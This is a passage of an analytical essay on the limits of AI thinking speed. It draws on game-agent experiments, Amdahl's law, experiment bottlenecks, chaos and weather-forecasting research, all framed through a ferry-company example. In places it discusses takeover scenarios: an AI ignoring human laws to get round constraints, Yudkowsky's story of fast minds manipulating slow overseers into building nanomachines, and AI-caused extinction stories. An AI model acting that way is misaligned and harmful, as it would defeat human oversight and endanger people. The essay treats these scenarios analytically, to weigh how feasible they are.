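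Across both games, the fully trained agent lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones when the budget was cut from 400 tokens to 50. A rival method that trains the model to act within a fixed limit lost 43% and 54%, and the conventionally trained model lost at least 97%. AgileThinker started from a much lower reward and lost 60% and 52%. It ran on the small conventionally trained model, so the result is weak evidence of how two threads would perform with a stronger model.

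The agents also failed in different ways. In the new Frogger task, the player must cross the road and come back. With 50 tokens per step, the conventionally trained model never made a fatal move, but it lost every game because it was still thinking when a car hit it. The agent with the fixed limit always acted in time but made a fatal move in 76% of games. The fully trained agent won 69% of games because it had learned from experience roughly when more thinking was worth the delay.

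In this task, training helped more than an eightfold increase in speed. The conventionally trained model won 49% of games even with 400 tokens per step. Speed still helped the fully trained agent, which won 95% at that setting.

It may be hard to repeat this training outside a game. Increasing the pace gradually requires control over how fast the world moves, and the ferry company can't control how fast its rival acts. It could practise against a simulated rival, but then it would learn timing that suits the simulation.

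### Opponents who act at the same time

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had language models fight each other in the video game Street Fighter, where the opponent, unlike a car or an apple, tries to win. The researchers sped up a three-billion-parameter model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes its answers worse if taken too far. Its opponent was the uncompressed version, which took 349 milliseconds to respond.

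| Response time of the compressed model | Matches won |
|---|---|
| 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 200 ms | 80% |
| 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 178 ms | 12.5% |

The mildest compression, in the first row, usually barely reduces quality, so that row comes closest to measuring speed alone. Responding about 1.6 times as fast added roughly 170 Elo points, more than the chess engine Fruit gained from any doubling of its time. But the faster fighter's advantage was mainly that it could act more often, rather than plan better. The game also accepts only about five actions a second, so cutting response time below 200 milliseconds brings no further benefit.

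In a simulated stock market, Kang and colleagues gave faster agents better prices. A 14-billion-parameter model earned 26.5% in a day when it responded in 0.7 seconds and 17.2% when it took 1.3 seconds. A smaller model responded faster, in about 0.4 seconds, but lost money because it made bad trades. The prices came from only two stocks on a single day, so the exact returns mean little.

In *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger gap in speed also failed to make up for poor decisions. The study put four language models at a time into a shooting game, with extended reasoning turned off. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to respond. Gemma-4 E4B, a much smaller model, took 0.065 seconds, making it about 50 times as fast. When the game waited for every player, Gemini scored 0.82 and Gemma 0.07. When it instead advanced every 40 milliseconds, Gemini fell to 0.54 and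 Gemma rose only to 0.11.

To isolate the effect of delay, Wang and colleagues slowed down one model, Qwen-3.5 27B. Adding three seconds to each response cut its score against rule-based opponents from 0.38 to 0.16. In a cooperative version of the game, they also gave Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each move. This improved its play when the game waited for its move, hardly helped when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds, and made its play worse when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds.

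Delay does much less harm when the world changes more slowly. In a building game, Gemini's success rate fell only from 0.45 to 0.40 when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds instead of pausing for its response, and in a cooking game it stayed at 0.55. In the cooperative shooting game, it fell from 0.70 to 0.05. The ferry company sets fares once a week, which is closer to the cooking game, so a few seconds' advantage would be worth nothing to it.

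Results in StarCraft II are similarly mixed, even with stronger models than the one in the 2024 test. *Orak* (2025) reports that three models got perfect scores against an easy opponent when the game paused while they responded. Without pauses, only GPT-4o got a perfect score, even though it took 27 seconds per response and GPT-4o mini took 20. All three scored zero against a hard opponent without pauses.

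### Thinking budgets far beyond the tests

At 54 tokens a second, a model can write about 33 million tokens between a rival's weekly meetings. That is a thousand times the largest budget that Wen and colleagues tested. The agents in their experiments were short of time, so extra speed often let them finish a plan before it went out of date. AgileThinker gained almost nothing from the last doubling of its budget. There is far more to work out in a market than in a game of Snake, so the gains might continue for longer there, but none of these experiments tested that.

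The opponents were also simpler than a human rival. The fighters and shooters responded to what happened in a match, but they didn't study an opponent over many matches and change their methods. A ferry company that twice loses passengers to sudden fare cuts will probably start preparing for another. The players also chose from a short list of actions, while a real business isn't limited to one.

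A shooting match lasts at most five minutes, and the player can see within moments whether a shot hit, whereas the ferry company has to wait for bookings to learn whether a fare cut worked.

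## Waiting for observations, experiments and physical actions

Suppose a fare trial at the ferry company used to take ten weeks: three of analysis, then seven of waiting for bookings. A system with a speed ratio of 50 finishes the analysis in about ten hours but still has to wait seven weeks, so the whole trial is only 1.42 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to a plan that mixes thinking with waiting. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *r* times faster, then:

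overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *r*)

| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | *r* = 10 | *r* = 50 | *r* = 10,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 99 | 100 |

Thinking takes 30% of the fare trial, so even instant thought would make it only 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Raising the speed ratio from 50 to 10,000 would save about ten hours out of seven weeks. On a job that is 99% thinking, the same increase would make the work almost three times as fast. A speed ratio is therefore little help in predicting how soon a plan will finish unless we also know *p*.

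Only thinking that holds up the next step counts towards *p*. Sandberg traces Amdahl's law to the critical path. If an analyst writes a report while a trial's sales figures are still coming in, writing it faster doesn't end the trial any sooner.

The formula gives a finishing time but not the quality of the result. For example, an airbag's controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire, and electronics could already do this in the early 1970s. According to Sandberg, faster computing has since mostly made the decision more sophisticated, though better sensors may have helped more.

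### Thinking during the wait

AI agents also spend much of their time waiting, for example while a program runs or a web search returns. *IdleSpec* (2026) measured these waits on MLE-Bench, where agents train models for machine-learning competitions. The waits lasted more than 12.5 times as long as the reasoning, so thinking took at most 7.4% of the total time. Even if thinking were instant, the agents would finish at most 1.08 times as fast.

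The researchers had the agent use the waits to draft plans, some assuming that the current step would succeed and others that it would fail. When the result arrived, the agent could use the drafts or ignore them. With the same 24 hours for each competition, it won medals in ten of 22 competitions (45.5%), up from eight (36.4%). With so few competitions, the gain could be partly luck. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, the method added six or seven percentage points when most waits were long enough to use. It added nothing when more than three-quarters of the waits were shorter than a single step of reasoning.

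In *Second Thought*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method with three models on three benchmarks. Four side threads checked assumptions, recalled earlier instructions, prepared next steps and looked for alternatives until the result came in. The agents needed fewer turns on average in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but their success rate rose significantly in only two. Many waits were very short, with tools taking about 1.3 seconds per turn in a timed test on coding tasks. These agents could have benefited from longer waits. When the researchers made the agent wait for the side threads to finish, its success rate on these tasks was 56.7%, compared with 52.0% when the results cut the threads off and 48.7% without side threads.

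The gains from more thinking eventually run out unless new information arrives. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which a system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from where it had started, although it kept finding connections among them. DeBardeleben suggests that a fresh starting point or a real test may then be more useful than another round of thinking.

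### Weak signals and slow machines

A decision can't safely come before the information it depends on. Sandberg argues that slow computation used to delay many decisions, but that with fast computers, the delay comes more from sensors and communication. Deciding sooner means accepting more uncertainty. For example, oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war, which was fought 40 years earlier. Trading programs had to react too quickly to double-check the news.

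Checking more often doesn't remove this limit. A sensor that takes *f* readings a second receives only 1/*f* of each second's light or sound in each reading. When the signal arrives at random, as photons do, a reading that averages *n* photons typically varies by about √*n*, so very short readings are mostly noise.

The ferry company's bookings behave in much the same way. Suppose it usually gets 2,400 a day, spread evenly, and wants to know whether a fare cut has increased them by 5%. In an hour it expects 100 bookings, and an increase of five would be too small to distinguish from the random variation of about ten. For a proportional increase *d* to be twice the random variation, the company needs about (2 ÷ *d*)² bookings. However often a system checks the total, it has to wait 16 hours for the 1,600 bookings needed to detect a 5% increase, and nearly 17 days for the 40,000 needed to detect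 a 1% increase.

Physical action is slow too. A command takes time to reach a machine, and large machines usually take longer to respond than small ones. If a ship takes five minutes to stop, a system with a speed ratio of 50 has the equivalent of more than four hours to think before the ship stops. Sandberg concludes that fast computing helps small systems with strong signals more than large systems with weak, uncertain ones.

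### What Amodei and Kelly say about the limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much extra intelligence is worth when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He imagines his "country of geniuses" working 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and lists what would still hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each depends on the last.
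- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Constraints from humans.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits.

He also lists physical laws and the unpredictability of some complex systems as constraints. An AI that ignored human laws could get around some of the constraints people impose, which matters for takeover scenarios, but it couldn't make cells grow faster.

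Amodei also expects intelligence to overcome some of these limits over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He thinks more talented researchers could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. That delay suggests ideas were sometimes scarcer than experiments, though one famous case isn't enough to show how often.

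The writer Kevin Kelly made a more sceptical argument in 2008, in The Technium's *Thinkism*. He was responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories and has advanced nanotechnology days later. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody could discover how the body ages by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer can simulate a cell faster than a real one grows, but researchers still have to test the simulation against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

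Part of the scenario has since come true. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures by computer. But it learned from a large collection of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which fits Kelly's argument. Kelly and Amodei both expect AI to speed up science, but they disagree mainly about how many slow experiments a much better thinker would still need.

### How much one observation can teach

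Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, also from 2008, suggests that the answer could be very few. In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after about six weeks, having sent roughly 4.2 million bits. Humanity has ten years to study this first image before the next one arrives. Physicists work out that the images show objects in five-dimensional space, and after three images they have a good theory of how the objects move.

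The senders are slow, rather dim aliens running our universe as a simulation. Humans learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and trick someone into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who are therefore about 60 billion times faster.

Yudkowsky argues that scientists learn only a tiny fraction of what they could from their data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty perfectly chosen bits could therefore pick out one theory from about a million, and a single webcam image contains millions. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. If he is right, a fast thinker could need far fewer experiments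 than Kelly assumes.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that those frames don't contain the necessary information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out air movements. Early evidence for general relativity came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tracked for centuries. A webcam can't detect any of these effects, and after 2,000 frames of a falling apple, another frame adds almost no new information.

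To illustrate the problem, titotal shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass and asks how an AI might deduce relativity from them. Both pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that didn't simulate gravity.

titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, because a theory can be worth considering long before anyone has good evidence for it. Yudkowsky also accepts that a bit teaches nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But an AI that wants to act on a theory needs evidence that separates it from its competitors. titotal agrees that an AI with all of humanity's experimental results could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did. In the same way, the ferry company's old bookings may contain a lot about how passengers respond to prices that nobody has noticed. They contain much less about how passengers would respond to a service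 it has never offered.

### Choosing which tests to run

A planner that has to wait for evidence can use the time to decide which evidence to get. The *value of information* of a test is how much the company expects to gain by seeing the result before it decides:

value of information = average payoff of the best choice after the result − payoff of the best choice now

Like a computation, a test has value only if its result could change the choice.

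Suppose the ferry company is considering an evening sailing. The service would earn £200,000 if there is enough demand and the port can turn the ship round in time, but lose £100,000 if either condition fails. The company puts the chance of enough demand at 50% and the chance of a quick enough turnaround at 60%, and treats the two as independent, so the chance of both is 30%. The expected result is a loss of £10,000, so on this information the company shouldn't start the service.

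It has six weeks to decide. There are four possible tests, each takes three weeks, and its staff can run only one at a time:

- Trial sailings would show for certain whether there is enough demand.
- A passenger survey would give the right answer about demand 90% of the time.
- A docking rehearsal would show for certain whether the port can turn the ship round in time.
- A fuel test would show whether running costs are £5,000 above or below the estimate.

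Half the time, the trial sailings will find enough demand. The service then has a 60% chance of success and is worth 0.6 × £200,000 − 0.4 × £100,000 = £80,000. Otherwise the company stays out and loses nothing. The trial is therefore worth half of £80,000, or £40,000, before its own cost. The same method gives the other values:

| Test | Alone | With trial sailings | With docking rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
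| Trial sailings | £40,000 | – | £60,000 |
| Passenger survey | £31,000 | £40,000 | £51,000 |
| Docking rehearsal | £30,000 | £60,000 | – |
| Fuel test | £0 | £40,000 | £30,000 |

The best pair of tests is the trial sailings and the docking rehearsal, which together are worth £60,000. A company that ranked the tests separately would choose the trial sailings and the survey, but that pair is worth no more than the trial sailings alone, because both measure demand. If the trial sailings cost over £9,000 more than the survey, the company should run the survey and the rehearsal instead.

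A person can do these sums in a few minutes, so a fast system needs something harder to do with its 300 weeks of thinking time. It could look for cheaper tests, search the port's records for past turnarounds that already settle the question, or look for uncertainties missing from the list. DeBardeleben warns that the projects in a research programme can all look plausible while resting on the same mistaken assumption, and he recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could expose it. Here, all four tests assume that the rival won't start its own evening sailing.

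The order of the tests matters too. If the trial sailings come first, the company can skip the rehearsal whenever they find too little demand, which happens half the time. Running both tests at once would let it decide after three weeks, but would waste half of the rehearsals and require a second crew, which more copies of the AI wouldn't provide.

A simulation could replace the rehearsal. Suppose a computer model of the harbour takes one night to run and predicts the turnaround correctly 90% of the time. Trial sailings plus the simulation are worth £52,000, and the company can decide after three weeks instead of six. But, as Kelly would point out, the company can establish that accuracy only by comparing the model's predictions with real dockings.

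### Whether thinking or experiments hold up AI research

AI research is a convenient place to measure this because the experiments run on computers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts propose experiments on eight research problems. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments one at a time on a single GPU, with a limit of 40 GPU hours. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much of that time each researcher needed to reach the same score.

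Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It chose better experiments, so it needed less than half the experiment time. In Amdahl's law, the waiting time is fixed, but choosing better experiments can shorten it. If the ferry company could cut its seven weeks of waiting by a factor of 2.3, a system with a speed ratio of 50 would finish the fare trial 3.2 times as fast, rather than 1.42 times. Such a cut may be impossible, because the trial depends on the passengers' pace.

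The 2.3 reflects good judgement, which may not come from extra thinking time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested extra thinking separately by making an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. At 54 tokens a second, writing that many takes about an hour. The model began to predict results in numbers and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

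A model that could predict a result accurately wouldn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from assuming that the score won't change and the smallest error that random variation allows. Models were worse than human experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

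These problems had unusually quick and clear feedback. When the researchers hid how they would score the work on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant.

Faster hardware didn't help an agent that designed poor experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent more powerful GPUs, and its papers' average score from automated reviewers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers blamed the agent's experiment design.

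Experiments on the largest AI models may be different. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power for experiments with more research labour. In their main model, labour easily replaces computing power, but in a second, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, labour hardly replaces it at all. If the second model is right, faster thinkers would soon be waiting for computing time. Which model is right depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones.

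In parts of mathematics, a computer can both find an answer and check it, so there is no outside experiment to wait for. DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network when there is a limit on how many links each point has and on how many links apart any two points are. Between the start of 2026 and 7 October, researchers replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 cases in a public table. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, but the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the burst. OpenAI's recent release of 722 mathematical manuscripts shows that checking can become the slow part even in mathematics. Many of the proofs have versions that a computer can verify, but the others may contain errors and need expert review.

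We have less evidence about fields where each experiment takes months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports no direct evidence on how much slow processes could hold back even AI research. Each attempt in *TasteVal* had to finish within five days, while a clinical trial often takes years.

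## How far ahead the world can be predicted

The ferry company has to plan its summer sailings in May. It can look up the tides for 14 August, because the movements of the Moon and Sun largely determine them and someone has already done the calculation. But it can't find out by May whether a storm will stop the ferry that day, even by running a trial. Everything anyone can measure in May is consistent with both a storm and a calm day, so thinking 50 times faster than a meteorologist wouldn't help an AI predict which it will be.

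More computation can improve a forecast of the tides, but a storm forecast is limited by the information available. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares how much intelligence helps in three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a cleverer player gains nothing. Computers have shown that human chess champions had plenty of room for improvement. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times, however intelligent they are.

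The *prediction horizon* is the time beyond which a forecast from the available observations is no better than a simple baseline, such as the average weather for August. Faster thinking can help a planner finish forecasts up to that horizon before they are needed, but extending the horizon usually takes better information.

### Why better measurement adds so little

In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present allows approximate predictions for only a limited time. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that a vast enough mind, knowing every force and the position of every object, would find nothing uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no mind ever knows these things exactly.

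Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is slightly wrong. After time *t*:

error = initial error × e<sup>λ*t*</sup>

The number λ (lambda), which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast the error grows. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one the planner can tolerate. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the horizon *T*:

*T* = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

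If errors double every day and the planner can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast horizon is about ten days. Measuring the present ten times more accurately adds 3.3 days. Doubling the horizon to 20 days requires measurements 1,000 times as accurate.

The formula doesn't include the speed ratio. A hundredfold speed advantage lets a chess search look an extra move or so ahead, but here it doesn't extend the prediction horizon unless the system uses its time to reduce the initial error or improve its model. It might do some of both, for example by using measurements it already has to estimate the present more accurately. That gain ends when it has extracted all the information in those measurements, and the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement.

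### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts works this out for a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 centimetres wide.

A ball whose path is a distance *b* off-centre hits the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. If two shots differ by a tiny distance d*b*, they hit at angles that differ by dθ = d*b* ÷ (*R* cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths then differ in direction by 2 dθ. They travel at least *L* before reaching the next disk, and cos θ is never more than 1, so:

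new error ≥ 2*L* × dθ ≥ (2*L* ÷ *R*) × d*b* = 5 × d*b*

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after *N* bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5<sup>*N*</sup>. Once the error reaches about 2 centimetres, the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
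| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring ten times more accurately extends the prediction by only 1.4 bounces. Improving the accuracy a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends it by fewer than nine.

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the final limit on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. That limit is too strict for a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, because the principle would allow an error roughly ten million times smaller than that for such a heavy object. But even if someone could build and measure a table that precisely, they could predict only about ten more bounces.

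### Testing the two-week limit on weather

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though the limit is often credited to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave the limit.

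Later work changed the figure only a little. Forecasts of a particular day's weather are now useful up to about ten days ahead. A 2019 study found that starting conditions ten times as accurate would extend this to about 15 days outside the tropics. If a tenfold improvement adds five days, the formula implies that errors double about every day and a half.

Under the formula, a small enough initial error allows a forecast to reach any horizon. Lorenz's "butterfly effect" is the stronger claim that the atmosphere has a limit no measurement can overcome, because errors in the smallest swirls of air grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added five days to the forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, even perfect measurement would add only ten days.

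Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran it from the recorded weather on a given day, compared its forecast with what happened, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this over longer and longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days. For 61 starting times, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

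Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments also partly made up for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, and its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of that gap arises because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data.

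In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted the model instead of the starting conditions, again with hindsight. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. Fitting a separate correction to the model for each day reduced it by 87%. A model with so much freedom to adjust may simply be fitting the known outcome. Vonich and Hakim now say that this makes them less certain that their earlier result shows a longer natural limit. The two-week figure is less secure than it once seemed, but nobody has yet forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead.

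### When leaving out detail helps

When a fast planner uses a weather model that learns from data, simulating the world in more detail to predict further ahead can backfire. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models don't show the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. The models learn the average effect of those movements on large weather systems, but not the errors the movements introduce.

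Pangu-Weather has versions that predict 24 hours or one hour ahead, and either can forecast further by feeding its output back in. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version's for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version has to chain 24 times as many predictions, so its errors have more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small artificial system, where they could vary the level of detail directly. Models trained on every detail of that system forecast its large-scale behaviour about seven times worse than models trained on the coarsest data.

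AI weather models also show that a confident claim about limits can be very wrong. Models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting weather from past data would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, which neural networks don't need to do.

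Beyond two weeks, the models have to predict something other than the weather on a particular day. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year. The models did well for up to 15 days, but in longer runs some became unstable, drifted away from realistic conditions or lost the seasons. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched the leading European physics-based system and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

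In one case, more computation did improve long-range forecasts. Reliable weather records cover only a few decades, which is too short to learn much about slow changes in the climate. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes using an existing AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather and training a second model on it. The second model forecasts weeks ahead in a single step, and its skill improved with more artificial data. After adjustment to real conditions, it did about as well as the European system. The existing records evidently contained information about the coming weeks that earlier AI models had not used, and a fast thinker could exploit similar unused information elsewhere.

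### Whether skill matters less over longer horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. They argue that its advantage will be largest in work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, and smallest in long-term strategy, such as raising a company's value over a decade. Many people would expect a superhuman planner to have its greatest advantage in long-term strategy.

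Their argument begins with how uncertainty grows over time. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but further ahead both become little better than the historical average. They expect the same in economics and politics. They cite advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to concentrate on questions where effort improves the forecast. Simple rules already answer the easiest questions, and even fancy statistical models do no better than chance on the hardest ones. If long-term strategy depends mainly on the hardest questions, a cleverer strategist will gain little.

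They also argue that elaborate strategies are fragile. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has worked out an answer to every reply. In business, a plan that needs ten things to happen in turn, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about 11% of the time. AI Impacts similarly discusses stories in which an AI causes human extinction by saying something that slightly changes someone's tone of voice. It argues that no intelligence could predict the chain of events in between, because something in it would be chaotic.

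Barak and Edelman argue that long-term work rewards cognitive skill less. As evidence, they use Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations. The last column shows how many standard deviations each occupation's average score is above the general average.

| Occupation | Average score | Above the general average |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
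| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman say that the politicians and company heads make decisions over longer horizons, or for more people, than the others. They argue that if information-processing skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders don't come from that group, even though the heads of large firms earn about three times as much as doctors.

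These figures support the argument only weakly. Among company heads, scores rise with the size of the firm, even though larger firms involve more people and so, in Barak and Edelman's view, should reward the skill less. The heads of the largest firms score almost the same as lawyers. No occupation in the table scores close to three standard deviations above average, not even medicine, where Barak and Edelman think the skill matters more.

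The table also shows only who gets each job, not how much better someone with a higher score would do it. Medical schools select applicants partly for academic ability, while voters may care more about charm. AI Impacts points out that the same pattern would appear if companies had to trade intelligence against qualities such as charisma. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman had already considered whether companies would do better with cleverer leaders, and thought it possible but not very plausible, given how much companies pay their leaders. That is a reasonable argument about human candidates, but it may not apply to an AI that could do 50 weeks of thinking between two weekly meetings.

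The division of jobs is also questionable. A reader of the essay objected that scientists often follow plans that take decades to produce results, while many companies focus on the next quarter and politicians on the next election. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

The first part of the argument holds up better, though AI Impacts makes two corrections. First, time should be measured against how quickly the system becomes unpredictable, rather than in years. Errors in a weather model double within days, but the slow movement of rock deep inside the Earth probably stays predictable for at least 100,000 years. Second, a long horizon reduces the benefit of each further unit of intelligence but doesn't make good heuristics easy to find, so a cleverer planner's advantage may shrink without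 disappearing.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion about conflict also depends on humans having AI tools of their own. Even if humans lacked those tools, their argument would still imply a limit on how much a fast thinker gains from predicting distant events in detail. It implies no such limit on the gains from making a long series of short-term decisions well, which is how a company head spends most of a decade.

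### Politics, wars and new technology

In *ForecastBench* (2024), better forecasters still had an advantage at six months, at least on questions generated from datasets. The paper compared superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model of the time. The superforecasters did better at 7, 30 and 180 days, and the model did better at 90. If skill stopped mattering at long horizons, good and bad forecasters should eventually do equally well, but six months is much shorter than the horizons Barak and Edelman have in mind.

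There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over decades. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), most technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead, and hardly anyone has checked the accuracy of longer ones. In one set that was checked, 13 of 18 predictions were right. That is impressive, but the number depends on how hard the questions were and how generously the judges marked them. One assessment counted a forecast as correct if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which is six years either way for a 20-year forecast. In the horizon formula, raising the tolerated error has the same effect as measuring more accurately.

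Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are more pessimistic about what AI can add. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that will spread over decades. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect that AI won't become meaningfully better than people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that these events have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

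Kapoor reached this position partly through his doctoral research, which he described on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. He and Narayanan found serious flaws in the methods behind models meant to predict civil wars. According to Prospect, they expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions. Forecasters have few past revolutions to learn from, and thinking faster doesn't give them more examples.

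*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that people can't tell from their own performance how random the world is. Human methods of predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then AlphaFold reached about 90%. Someone looking only at the human results might have taken 40% for the limit. But a protein's chain of building blocks largely determines its shape, so the information needed to predict the shape was available. Nobody knows if the facts available a year before a revolution determine whether it will happen.

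The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes one way to measure how close a forecaster is to the limit of what can be predicted. Researchers generate artificial data from a rule they have chosen, calculate the smallest average error that any forecaster could achieve, and compare a model's error with it. This method doesn't work for real politics because nobody knows the underlying rule, so the best available test is whether AI forecasters keep improving after they surpass the best human forecasters.

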